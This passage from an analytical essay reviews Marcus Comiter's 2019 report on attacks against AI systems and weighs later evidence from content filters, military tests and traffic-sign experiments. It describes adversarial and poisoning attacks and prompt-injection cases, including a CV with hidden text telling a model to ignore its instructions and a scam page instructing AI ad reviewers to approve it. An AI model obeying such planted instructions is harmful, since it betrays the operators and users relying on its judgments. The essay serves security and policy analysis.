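# Marcus Comiter on the sectors most exposed to attacks on AI: content filters, the military, vehicles, police and civil society

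## What the report claims and how it ranks the five areas

*Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by Marcus Comiter, is a policy report about the deliberate manipulation of AI systems. Comiter was then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard University and a non-resident fellow of the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, the Harvard Kennedy School research centre that published the report. He told policymakers that the machine-learning systems then spreading through companies, police forces and the military had a weakness that ordinary computer security would not remove. He named five areas of society where he thought this weakness was most pressing. He proposed "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for card payments, that would require operators to plan for attacks before deploying a system.

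Comiter defines an AI attack as deliberate interference with an AI system to make it malfunction, and he distinguishes two kinds. In an input attack, which researchers also call evasion, the attacker alters what goes into the system but not the system itself. For example, an attacker can change the pixels in a photograph of a panda by amounts too small for anyone to see, so that a system that recognised the original labels the altered picture a monkey. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the system before anyone uses it. If someone replaces some of the training photographs labelled "Alice" with photographs of Bob, a face-recognition lock meant to admit Alice and refuse Bob will learn to identify Bob as Alice and let him in.

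According to Comiter, an attacker may want to cause damage, say by making a self-driving car ignore a stop sign, or to hide something, such as terrorist propaganda that a platform would otherwise block. An attacker may also want to make people lose faith in a system. If a video alarm goes off for every stray cat, its owners may switch it off, and a real intruder can then walk past it.

In the Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, called the work "pretty decent" and the problems "very real", but objected to the term "AI attack". He said security researchers use the term adversarial learning, so anyone who searches for Comiter's term will miss the relevant literature. Comiter's definition is also very broad. It covers crude tricks that happen to fool a machine as well as mathematically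 optimised ones, which matters when judging whether such attacks really happen.

### Why he thought nobody could patch it

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter argues that AI attacks exploit the way machine learning works. Ordinary security holes, by contrast, come from programmers' mistakes and can be closed by correcting the code. A machine learning system extracts statistical patterns from examples, and these patterns are brittle, so they may fail on data that differ only slightly from the examples. Attackers have an advantage because they can try unlimited alterations, while the examples are finite. Even a model built without errors from clean data is therefore open to input attacks. Everything the system learns comes from its data, so an attacker who corrupts the data corrupts all of it. And since nobody fully understands what a deep neural network has learned, an operator can hardly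 tell an attack from an ordinary bad result.

Comiter wrote that the weakness "currently" had no fix and that this would hold "for the foreseeable future", but that researchers might one day find "a technical silver bullet". A fair test of his claim is therefore whether they have found one since.

Defences against such attacks had a poor record when Comiter wrote. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. Most attacks of the period relied on gradients, which show an attacker how to change an input to push the system towards error. Several of the defences seemed to work only because they spoiled that calculation, and the researchers got round seven of the nine once they adapted their attacks. Policy writers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)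 took much the same view as Comiter. CSET's *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition* says that machine-learning systems "cannot simply be patched", and its *Hacking AI* tells policymakers that using machine learning means accepting new vulnerabilities.

By 2025 the debate had largely moved to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and to prompt injection, an attack that did not yet have a name when Comiter wrote. In prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in material that a language model will read. For example, a job applicant might put invisible text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. By Comiter's definition this is an input attack, because it does not change the model itself.

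*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares prompt injection with an old attack on websites, in which a visitor types a database command into a form and the database runs it. Developers fixed that with queries that mark whatever the visitor typed as data, so that the database can never treat it as a command. No such fix is available for a language model, because it predicts the next piece of text from a single run of text, with no internal distinction between commands and data. David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. He advises developers to assume that an attacker can confuse the model and to limit what the model can do.

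The Australian Signals Directorate also holds that prompt injection cannot be fixed and urges controls on the software around the model, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, quotes Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. A month earlier, American and Australian agencies issued joint guidance on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. The guidance advises organisations to start with lower-risk tasks, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

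This supports Comiter's conclusion better than it supports his reasoning. He blamed brittle patterns learned from too few examples. The British argument is that language models have no boundary between instructions and data, and it would hold even if their patterns were not brittle. These statements also don't cover the image classifiers in cars, drones and police cameras, which he mostly had in mind. Still, seven years later, governments are telling developers that the newest and most widely used kind of AI has an input weakness with no known fix. David C also concludes, as Comiter might have, that a language model may not be a good choice for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

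### An order he never wrote down

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter calls five areas the most pressing vulnerable ones and asks for immediate attention to all of them. They are content filters, which find and remove forbidden material on online platforms; the military; law enforcement; human tasks that companies are handing over to AI, above all driving; and civil society, where an attack may protect people from the state. He does not score or rank them. He numbers the middle three, calling the military "a second major AI attack surface", but the numbers show only the order of discussion. Content filters and civil society have no number.

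A reader who wants an order has to piece one together from three passages that he wrote for other purposes. The most systematic is what he calls the AI suitability test, five questions for anyone deciding how much AI to use for a task:

1. Value: what does the AI system add?
2. Ease of attack: how easily could an adversary attack it?
3. Damage: what harm would an attack do?
4. Opportunity cost: what does society or the operator lose by not building it?
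5. Alternatives: is there some other way to do the job?

Comiter includes likelihood under damage, which is meant to combine the chance of an attack with its consequences, rather than making it a separate question. Ease of attack depends partly on whether the training data are public or an enemy could assemble similar data, as it could for a system meant to recognise the enemy's own aircraft. Comiter gives no weights or formula, and he grants that value is subjective. The outcome is a level of AI use, ranging from full autonomy through human oversight to no AI.

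Comiter works through only one application at length, the filtering of extremist content. It passes, partly because a successful attack would at worst leave the platform as if it had no filter, which puts filters low on damage. He does not make this comparison for the other areas, but a car that misreads a sign can kill someone who would have been safe with a human driver, so its worst case is worse than doing without AI. The same is true of a weapon that picks the wrong target.

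The second passage in the Belfer Center report is about compulsory rules. Comiter wants compliance to be mandatory for government uses of AI, for companies selling AI to government, and for high-risk private uses, naming content filters and self-driving vehicles. This hardly separates the five areas, because it covers the military and the police as parts of government and mentions filters and vehicles by name, leaving out only civil society. If anything, it puts filters on the same level as vehicles, which is hard to reconcile with the low damage he assigns to filters in the suitability test.

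Later, when discussing the drawbacks of his programme, he accepts that regulators cannot watch everything and should save their closest attention for uses that present "an outsized danger". His examples are products for law enforcement, intelligence and the military, and applications that affect public safety, such as self-driving cars. He leaves out content filters, but this is weak evidence of how he ranks them, since he introduces the list with "may include" and puts content filters first again in his conclusion. Still, the omission fits the suitability test, and two of the three passages point the same way.

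The report implicitly ranks the military, the police and self-driving vehicles highest, with content filters somewhat below, and leaves civil society unranked. Within the top group, Comiter explicitly compares only the police and the military. He thinks police systems are easier to attack because local forces buy off-the-shelf products from many suppliers and lack the military's classified networks and in-house experts.

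The table collects what he wrote about each area in the Belfer Center report. A dash means that he is silent.

| Area | Stakes | Ease of attack | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content filters | First and often only line of defence against extremism online; yet at worst an attack leaves the platform with no working filter | Digital files are easier to doctor than physical objects; attackers can keep uploading variants | Attacks will probably go "wholly unnoticed" |
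| Military | AI will be critical in the next major war; one compromised dataset could expose many systems | Enemies can capture equipment and steal shared data or models, though the military defends itself better than the police | "Difficult, if not impossible" in battle |
| Law enforcement | Criminals escape recognition; police at a disadvantage against advanced adversaries | Significantly easier than in the military | No estimate, but many local forces lack the expertise to identify attacks |
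| Human tasks, above all driving | Millions exposed to danger daily; airport and border security | A few pieces of tape may do; an attacker can buy a car to get at its model | Tape on a sign is visible but may pass for ordinary vandalism |
| Civil society | Protection for people under state surveillance | Patterned glasses degrade face recognition | — |

The ranking is loose mainly because the entries do not share a unit. "Millions exposed to danger" and "critical in the next major war" are both grave, but the text gives no way to weigh one against the other. Many of the entries on ease of attack also describe attackers' access without estimating how often they would succeed.

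Comiter worries about monocultures, his word for many applications relying on one shared model or dataset, so that an attack on one works on all. This risk does not follow the report's implied order. He saw monocultures forming where companies rent a ready-made system from a third party, and gives content filters as an example. Car makers were each building their own systems, which limits how widely a single attack could work. By this measure, content filters are more exposed than vehicles, and the military is also exposed because of its shared datasets.

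### Whether anyone would bother

A ranking by damage means little if nobody attacks, and Comiter expected the objection that AI attacks take too much skill. In the Belfer Center report, he answers it by showing how little an attacker needs to know. If the attacker has the model (a white-box attack), free software can use textbook methods to produce the altered input automatically. An attacker who has only the training data can build a copy of the model and practise on that, since inputs that fool the copy tend to fool the original too. If the attacker doesn't have that data, a similar dataset will do. Where a company sells access to its model online, the answers the model returns are enough. An attacker with none of these can use trial and error, uploading altered versions of a banned picture until one stays up. Comiter concedes that attacks made without access to the model, known as black-box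 attacks, may be harder to craft.

He adds that a laptop or gaming computer can do the work, and cites deepfakes, fake videos made with AI, as a precedent. Deepfakes came out of advanced research, but once somebody had put the technique in an app, people with no technical background were making fake celebrity pornography and sharing it on Reddit. Tools for crafting AI attacks already existed in 2019, and he writes that turning them into a one-click product would be "a weekend project". He concludes that such attacks would be within reach of individuals as well as hostile states.

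The deepfake precedent shows that difficulty would not stop people from attacking AI systems for long, but it isn't evidence that many people would want to. The people who made deepfakes wanted the videos, and the app was the easiest way to get them. Somebody who wants to get past a detector usually has other ways of doing it.

This is the main point of the reply in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry. They looked through the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model. Then they asked a security company for data from its working detector of phishing pages, the fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most were unlike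 anything in its training data, and in a sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

Two further cases concern the effort an attack takes. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector that entrants could only query, the winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both teams relied solely on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam detector has several layers, only some of which use machine learning. The first layers exist to stop attacks at scale, including those that work by repeated queries, and the detector does not return its verdict at once. This makes the trial and error Comiter describes much less simple than he suggests. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that practitioners have given adversarial machine learning a low priority because simple tactics are enough for attackers.

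The empty database is weak evidence against Comiter in particular, because he predicted that many attacks would go unnoticed, and unnoticed attacks do not get reported. The phishing study is better evidence, but it covers only pages that made the detector hesitate, so it would miss an attack made well enough to get a confident wrong answer. On whether real attackers compute gradients, the researchers wrote in their conference slides, "We cannot prove it (yet)". A decades-old trick that fools a machine-learning detector is still an AI attack under Comiter's broad definition, but the evidence weakens his picture of the attacker as a person with an optimisation tool and a stolen dataset.

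Later papers repeat the finding more than they test it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on software that watches networks for intruders, cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of evidence, but adds that outsiders can't see such a system's gradients or query it freely. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, also cite Apruzzese and colleagues in judging that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones, "assuming cyber access", which is a large assumption for an attacker outside the network.

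Smith and Ingram, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, cite cases of their own. Early in 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In late 2022 attackers planted a fake component of PyTorch, a common AI toolkit. The component copied private files from the machines that installed it. Neither case involved making an AI system malfunction, so neither counts as an AI attack in Comiter's sense, but both support his complaint that people handle model files carelessly.

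*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that even an attacker who computes no gradients can make random changes to a file and keep whichever works best, which is much the same search without gradients to guide it. The paper assumes such an attacker but does not report one.

The same gap between possible and recorded attacks has reappeared with prompt injection. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that OWASP's August 2026 list ranked it first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running. Ranked on recorded incidents alone, it would have missed the top ten. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it hard, so that fewer clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but incident counts would also be low if attackers were finding something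 easier to do.

Apruzzese and colleagues state a general economic rule that a real attacker takes the cheapest route to the objective. Comiter's suitability test omits this consideration. It covers whether the defender has an alternative to AI, but not whether the attacker could reach the same objective without attacking the AI.

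## Content filters

Comiter first points to scale in arguing that content filters are a pressing weakness. He writes in the Belfer Center report that people were sharing more than three billion images a day, and that software was the main, perhaps the only, tool that could check them. His example is Facebook, where algorithms had flagged 96% of the 21 million pieces of lewd content removed in the first quarter of 2018.

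Comiter reasoned that groups already exploiting social media would be among the first to attack content filters once the filters became good enough to stop them, because they knew how useful the platforms were to them. ISIS had recruited through social media, nationalists in Myanmar had used Facebook to incite violence against the Rohingya, and misinformation campaigns had tried to sway elections in the United States and Europe.

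Filters are also a convenient target. A doctored stop sign has to fool a car from several distances and in changing light, whereas a picture file reaches the filter much as the attacker left it, so the changes can be too small to see. A company usually finds out when someone shuts down its network, but a filter that misses a video lets it through without any alert. This is true of every miss, whether or not an attacker caused it. A platform can learn what its filter misses only by checking what got through, which is why Comiter asks for periodic manual audits.

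### Matching old pictures and judging new ones

Comiter gives Microsoft's PhotoDNA as his example of a filter that websites could rent instead of building their own. He treats it as AI, but it works quite differently from the other systems in his report. PhotoDNA reduces a picture to a short numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of images that people have already identified as child abuse. This technique, called perceptual hashing, gives similar pictures similar fingerprints, so a resized copy still matches. The software reports any picture whose fingerprint is close enough to one on the list, but it cannot identify what the picture shows.

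A classifier, by contrast, learns from thousands of labelled examples and then scores pictures that nobody has reviewed. Matching misses all new material and any copy altered so much that its fingerprint is no longer close to the original's. A classifier can catch new material, but it may misclassify pictures unlike its examples, and it may flag innocent pictures that resemble forbidden ones.

PhotoDNA does not use learned patterns, so an attacker has no brittle ones to exploit. This matters for Comiter's claim that nobody can patch these systems. If someone alters a picture to escape PhotoDNA and a moderator finds the altered copy, the operator can add its fingerprint to the list, and the filter will then catch that copy and others close to it.

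### The Christchurch video

On 15 March 2019 a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Comiter cites the aftermath as a lesson for planning responses to attacks. He writes that Facebook's algorithms stopped 1.2 million of 1.5 million known uploads of the video and that the company needed other techniques for the remaining 300,000, but he does not say how those copies got past the algorithms.

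Facebook's own account involves both kinds of filter. In *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack*, Rosen (2019), then a Facebook vice president, explains that the company's automatic detection did not flag the original broadcast. He said such systems need many thousands of examples, and footage of this kind is rare. The systems also had to distinguish real shootings from live-streamed video games, or false alarms would overwhelm the reviewers.

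Matching uploads against the original video worked better. Sonderby (2019) writes in *Update on New Zealand* that Facebook fingerprinted the original so that its software could automatically remove visually similar uploads. The software missed some copies because a core group kept uploading versions edited to defeat detection. Many other people unintentionally made the video harder to match by filming a television or recording their own screen, and websites re-cut it to attract visitors. Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct variants. It began matching soundtracks as well as pictures, and shared the variants with other companies through a common database.

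According to Facebook's account, the copies that got through were made by simple edits and re-recordings. Neither statement mentions a mathematically computed attack, and the edits and re-recordings are enough to explain what happened. Rosen does not say how many of the 300,000 copies were deliberate evasions, so the AI attacks among them can't be counted, even under Comiter's broad definition. Someone who filmed a news broadcast to show a friend, for example, was not attacking a filter. The total of 1.5 million also excludes any copies that Facebook never found.

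### Disguised advertisements in China

In *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues provide better evidence of how people deliberately evade filters. They collected 4.04 million images from the Chinese forum Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo between March and August 2018, looking for sexual images that advertised something and had been altered to escape detection.

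Their software first kept only pictures containing text or a QR code, since an advertisement needs contact details. It then located each person in the picture and assessed that region separately, because the researchers assumed that advertisers who obscure everything lose their customers. Finally, it ran the remaining pictures through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept those that at least one detector had missed. On a hand-labelled test set of 500 pictures, it found 85% of the genuine cases, and 91% of the pictures it reported were genuine.

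The search produced 4,353 pictures, about one in 930. Of these, 35.6% got past all four detectors. The researchers had already discarded every picture that all four detectors caught, so this figure is not the share of disguised pictures that would get through.

The disguises were ordinary picture-editing effects that any viewer would notice. The researchers also searched the pictures they had found for the invisible, computed alterations that Comiter stresses, and found none. To check that their software could detect such alterations, they made 200 altered pictures designed to fool Yahoo's detector. Yahoo's detector missed all 200, while the researchers' software caught 196. They concluded that the advertisers were probably relying on a fixed set of editing tricks. The check covered attacks on only one detector, but it makes it less likely that the researchers overlooked many computed attacks.

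An advertiser has little reason to make the changes to a picture invisible. Customers have to recognise what the picture shows, but they don't mind if it looks odd. Invisible changes are worth the trouble mainly when a person will also inspect the picture. Reusing an image also took little effort, and in the largest campaign 1,238 of 1,325 pictures were variants of a single image.

It is less clear how common this is elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues found only six such pictures among 80,000 on Twitter, and they suggest that strict Chinese censorship gives advertisers more reason to disguise their images. The disguised images were input attacks by Comiter's definition, and people were making many of them the year before his report appeared. He was right that filters would attract attackers, but these attackers were mostly selling pornography and did not need the optimisation tools he worried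 about.

### Language models as reviewers

The filters have since changed. Meta (2026), the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that it would introduce more advanced AI moderation over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. By June they had replaced half of all requests for human review, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to raise that share to 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The change also covers advertisements, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

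Meta justifies the change partly by pointing to offenders who constantly change tactics, as in drug sales and scams. It says technology is better suited to this work and that the new systems can adapt to new code words and emoji meanings. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. That is a good reason to expect them to handle disguised language better, but a comparison with human reviewers doesn't show how they would perform against someone trying to fool these systems specifically.

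Content moderation that uses language models is also vulnerable to prompt injection, because the model reads an advertiser's words together with its own instructions. In December 2025 Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a scam page that tried to exploit this. The page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its code also contained instructions, invisible to shoppers, for any AI reviewer to approve the advertisement. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on one such page, possibly because the scammer didn't know which would work.

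Unit 42 calls this the first reported case aimed at AI review of advertisements. It uses the word "bypass" in a heading, but says in the text that it knows of no confirmed success against a working reviewer. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes programs on the company's network that carried hidden instructions meant to mislead its detection systems. Google searched web pages for telltale phrases, had people check the results, and found a range of attempts to manipulate AI systems. These reports are good evidence that people are attempting such attacks, but they provide little evidence of how often the attempts succeed.

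Attacks have become easier, though. An attacker can write a hidden instruction in ordinary language, without mathematics, a stolen dataset or a copy of the model. If real attackers choose the easiest route, as Apruzzese and colleagues argue, attacks on filters should become more common as language models take over the reviewing. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) shows that the older method of computing alterations to an image can also still mislead commercial vision models, including their content filters.

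### Whether a beaten filter is no worse than none

Extremist-content filtering passes Comiter's suitability test even though he grants that the filters are vulnerable. He judges them valuable, thinks they may be the only way to handle the volume of content, and says that a successful attack on them would be "an outcome no worse than not deploying them in the first place". He still wants people to audit the results and to review more material themselves when they find signs of an attack. He does not discuss opportunity cost separately, but going without filters would mean losing the value he describes.

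Comiter's answer on alternatives needs qualifying because fingerprint matching also works at scale. It worked in the Christchurch case, where the classifier had failed. But it can start only after somebody has identified the original, so a platform still needs classifiers or people to find new material.

The answer on damage is weaker because it depends on the assumption that a platform whose filter has been beaten is otherwise the same as one that never had a filter. Without a filter, a company would have to hire more reviewers or restrict what people can upload. A company that trusts its filter can cut back on reviewers, and a successful attack then leaves it without a working filter or enough reviewers.

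In 2019 Rosen said Meta had about 15,000 content reviewers and that people would remain part of the work. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes a Guardian report of November 2026 in which an employee described "skeleton teams", some of which had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Meta says people will still make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. It also says its systems make 13% fewer mistakes than humans and find 10% more violations. Even if those averages are right, they don't show who would take over when an attack makes the systems fail.

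Comiter's argument still partly holds at this scale. Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). No plausible number of reviewers could have done that work, so a platform with no filter would also be in a very bad state. The loss of reviewers probably matters more when an attack gets one kind of material past the filter in an area that people used to check.

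Meta estimates the prevalence of forbidden content by having reviewers label samples, which is close to the audits Comiter recommended. On Instagram, the estimate for nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and Meta attributes the apparent increase to changes in reviewer training and workflow. If such changes can move the estimate that much, a small, targeted attack could easily go unnoticed in it.

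A compromised filter can also be worse than no filter because an attacker may cause it to remove lawful material. Comiter's account of poisoning allows for this. Someone who corrupts the training examples could teach a filter to treat a rival's posts as extremist, and if innocent pictures were added to a fingerprint list, the filter would also remove them. None of the field cases above involved such an attack. The closest case in Unit 42's catalogue is a web page that deliberately triggers safety filters so that AI assistants refuse to process it, which restricts access to that page but does not take down anyone else's.

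Wrongful removals also happen without an attacker. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports an insider's complaint that the models remove or hide harmless content and that there is too little oversight. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees also told the Guardian that users now find it harder to get mistakes corrected. Meta denies that its system is dysfunctional and points to its appeals process. If the employees are right, victims of a deliberate attack would also find it harder to get wrongful removals corrected.

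In his worked example, Comiter rates the damage from a beaten content filter as low, yet he lists content filters among the high-risk uses that need compulsory rules. He reserves those rules for uses where an attack would have "severe societal and public safety consequences", and he warns elsewhere that beaten filters would leave important parts of society defenceless. It helps explain the difference that he compares a beaten filter with never having had one in the suitability test, but with a filter that works in the warning. The second comparison is more realistic for a platform that has already reorganised its staff around the filter, and by that comparison the damage is greater than in his worked example.

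## Military systems and self-driving vehicles

The military and self-driving vehicles come near the top of Comiter's implied ranking mainly because a failure there can kill someone. Researchers have since used drones, radar images and ordinary cars to test whether an attacker could cause such a failure.

### Inflatable tanks and captured drones

In the Belfer Center report, Comiter introduces AI attacks with a deception from the Second World War. The Allies wanted the Germans to expect a landing at the Pas de Calais instead of Normandy, so General George Patton's First United States Army Group assembled what looked like hundreds of tanks and other vehicles on the opposite side of the Channel. The tanks were painted balloons, but German reconnaissance took them for real ones because it looked for the shapes and markings of tanks in aerial photographs. Comiter argues that machine-learning systems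 have the same flaw because they also match patterns. He thinks they are even easier to fool, because a few stray marks may be enough, whereas the balloons had to look like tanks to a person.

The story supports Comiter less than he suggests. The German analysts were people, so it shows that deception works on anyone who has to judge from aerial photographs, with or without AI. The balloons were also decoys, meant to make the enemy see something that wasn't there. Most of the later experiments address a different problem, hiding something that is there.

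Comiter gives four reasons why the military is especially exposed:

- **Captured equipment.** Drones and weapons increasingly carry their AI models on board, because battlefield links to a distant data centre may be too slow or jammed. An enemy who captures the machine gets the model too.
- **Shared datasets and models.** Military data are expensive to collect and prepare, so different branches will want to reuse them. A single theft or corruption could then affect every system that depends on them.
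- **Outsourced labelling.** Somebody has to label the training examples, which is slow work that may go to contractors or non-experts. This makes it harder to control who sees the data or alters them.
- **Attacks held in reserve.** An enemy who has worked out an attack may save it for a decisive moment, so the system's performance gives no warning until the worst has happened.

Comiter's clearest example is a system that identifies an adversary's aircraft from their radar signatures. Even if the country building it collects the data itself, encrypts them and never suffers a break-in, the adversary can record its own aircraft's signatures, train a copy of the system and practise attacks on the copy. He concludes that AI may be a poor choice for this job. The copy is useful only if the adversary's recordings are similar enough to the other side's. The adversary could also alter its aircraft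 while the other side is collecting data, so that the training set is wrong from the start.

### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

In 2022, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues examined such attacks for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*. They imagined an American force using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. The enemy could hide it only by changing physical objects or its own transmissions. The researchers did not consider an enemy who breaks into American networks to alter the images, because an enemy with that access could do more destructive things.

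One experiment bears on the aircraft example, although it used small pictures of things such as dogs, cars and ships. A simple classifier labelled 73% of them correctly. When the attacker had a complete copy of the model, accuracy fell to 8%. An attacker without the model's design or training data, who built a substitute from other pictures, still reduced it to 18%. Blurring the attacker's pictures to imitate a different sensor raised accuracy only to 20%. Keeping the model and its data secret therefore preserved about ten percentage points of accuracy, roughly as Comiter's example suggests. But the researchers warn that the picture collection is very uniform, so the substitute may have resembled the original unusually closely. Two sides' radar recordings of the same aircraft could easily differ more.

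Attacks were much harder to carry out in the open. The researchers attached printed patterns to a Jeep Wrangler, drove it through desert and scrub, and filmed it from a drone at up to 400 feet. They had computed the patterns with full knowledge of the three detection models being attacked. Patterns added digitally to images had cut detection almost to zero. The printed ones disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet, where they no longer showed up clearly on camera. Surveillance aircraft operate from much farther away, and the researchers estimated that a pattern would need to be at least the size of a football field to work at those distances.

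They add that even a pattern that worked 99% of the time would let the detector recognise a moving vehicle every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video. This assumes that errors in successive frames are unrelated, which is doubtful because the frames look almost the same. The altitude limit is also less reassuring for small attack drones, which have to fly low to hit a target.

Zhang and colleagues simulated foot-wide metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots in radar images, on top of military vehicles. The detector's precision score, which covers both locating a vehicle and naming its type, fell from 57% to 32%. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. Reflectors are cheap and portable, but they draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.

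The results for intercepted speech are closer to what Apruzzese and colleagues found with phishing pages. A system that recognised Mandarin speakers was right 82% of the time. A mathematically optimised disturbance reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32%. The optimised attack was at a slight disadvantage because its inventors had designed it to fool transcription software, but an enemy with a radio would still have little reason to use it.

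Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the American military than academic research implies. They did not study decoys such as Patton's balloons, because of limited time and resources and their sponsor's preference.

### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, satellite images showed Russian bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. Ukraine had repeatedly attacked the base with drones and had also begun to use missiles that find their targets with infrared images. According to The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in September 2024 that "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty" recognising a plane with tyres on its wings.

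Putting tyres on aircraft is an input attack by Comiter's definition if the target is an AI system, and it needs no stolen model or computed pattern. But the missiles may not use AI in his sense. Their seekers compare images with a stored library, which need not involve learning, just as PhotoDNA does not. The War Zone also gives no case in which tyres saved an aircraft. Russia has also painted silhouettes of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw missiles away from real ones. These silhouettes are much closer to the inflatable tanks than anything in the RAND experiments.

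Moore was mainly worried about how quickly a military can respond. If retraining a model to recognise planes with tyres takes six months, she said, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic. They expect a fix to take days or weeks to develop and hours to install, and they call retraining against a known example often trivial. But somebody has to notice the attack first, which they concede is hard when it makes a system miss something. Comiter makes a similar point about attacks held in reserve. Tyres are visible from space, but an enemy who uses a subtler trick only once may leave no examples for retraining.

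Moore wants the people using these systems to label new images and retrain the models themselves. This would speed up the response, but it would also let more people alter military training data, a risk Comiter warned about.

The American military is still trying to find out how serious the danger is. In March 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced SABER, a two-year programme to build a team that attacks the military's own AI-equipped ground vehicles and drones in realistic exercises. Most earlier demonstrations took place in laboratories, where researchers controlled the data and had access to the AI's inner workings, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). On its programme page, *SABER*, DARPA says the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". Comiter had recommended something similar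 to the programme in 2019, when he urged the United States to develop attacks on enemy AI and then try them on its own systems.

Nathaniel Bastian, who manages SABER, thinks testers have concentrated too much on the model. He lists other places an enemy could interfere, including the surroundings, the sensors, the data pipeline and the communication links, in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*. The exercises start with ground vehicles and move on to drones. BAE Systems received a $3.9 million contract for the work in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA is more cautious than Comiter, who treated the danger as established, but its position doesn't support RAND's reassurance either.

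### Tape on a stop sign

Comiter opens the Belfer Center report with his best-known example, a terrorist who turns a stop sign into a green light "in the eyes of a self-driving ..." by putting a few pieces of tape on it. His source is *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017), by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, whose experiment was narrower than he describes.

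The researchers computed a set of black and white stickers that could pass for street art. Their classifier labelled a real stop sign with these stickers as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the images taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a car driving towards the sign. The classifier could not have output "green light", because it could choose only among 17 kinds of road sign. Comiter's mistake hardly matters for safety, since a car that detects a speed limit sign instead of a stop sign will also drive into the junction.

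A more important limitation is that the experiment didn't use a production car. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves and had full access to it when they designed the stickers. They filmed with a smartphone mounted on a car going no faster than 20 mph, and they cropped the images to the sign by hand. A real car has to find the sign in the whole scene first. An early reply raised this objection in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt's team answered that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. In July 2019, a month before Comiter's report came out, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* described altered signs that consistently misled a commercial car's recognition system in real driving. Comiter's general claim therefore had evidence to support it at the time, but only from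 a single system.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large-scale test of such attacks on commercial systems. They drove four recent car models from leading American-market brands past doctored signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, trying three published methods of hiding stop signs and 25 mph signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they computed their patterns on two publicly available types of model and hoped the patterns would also work on the cars.

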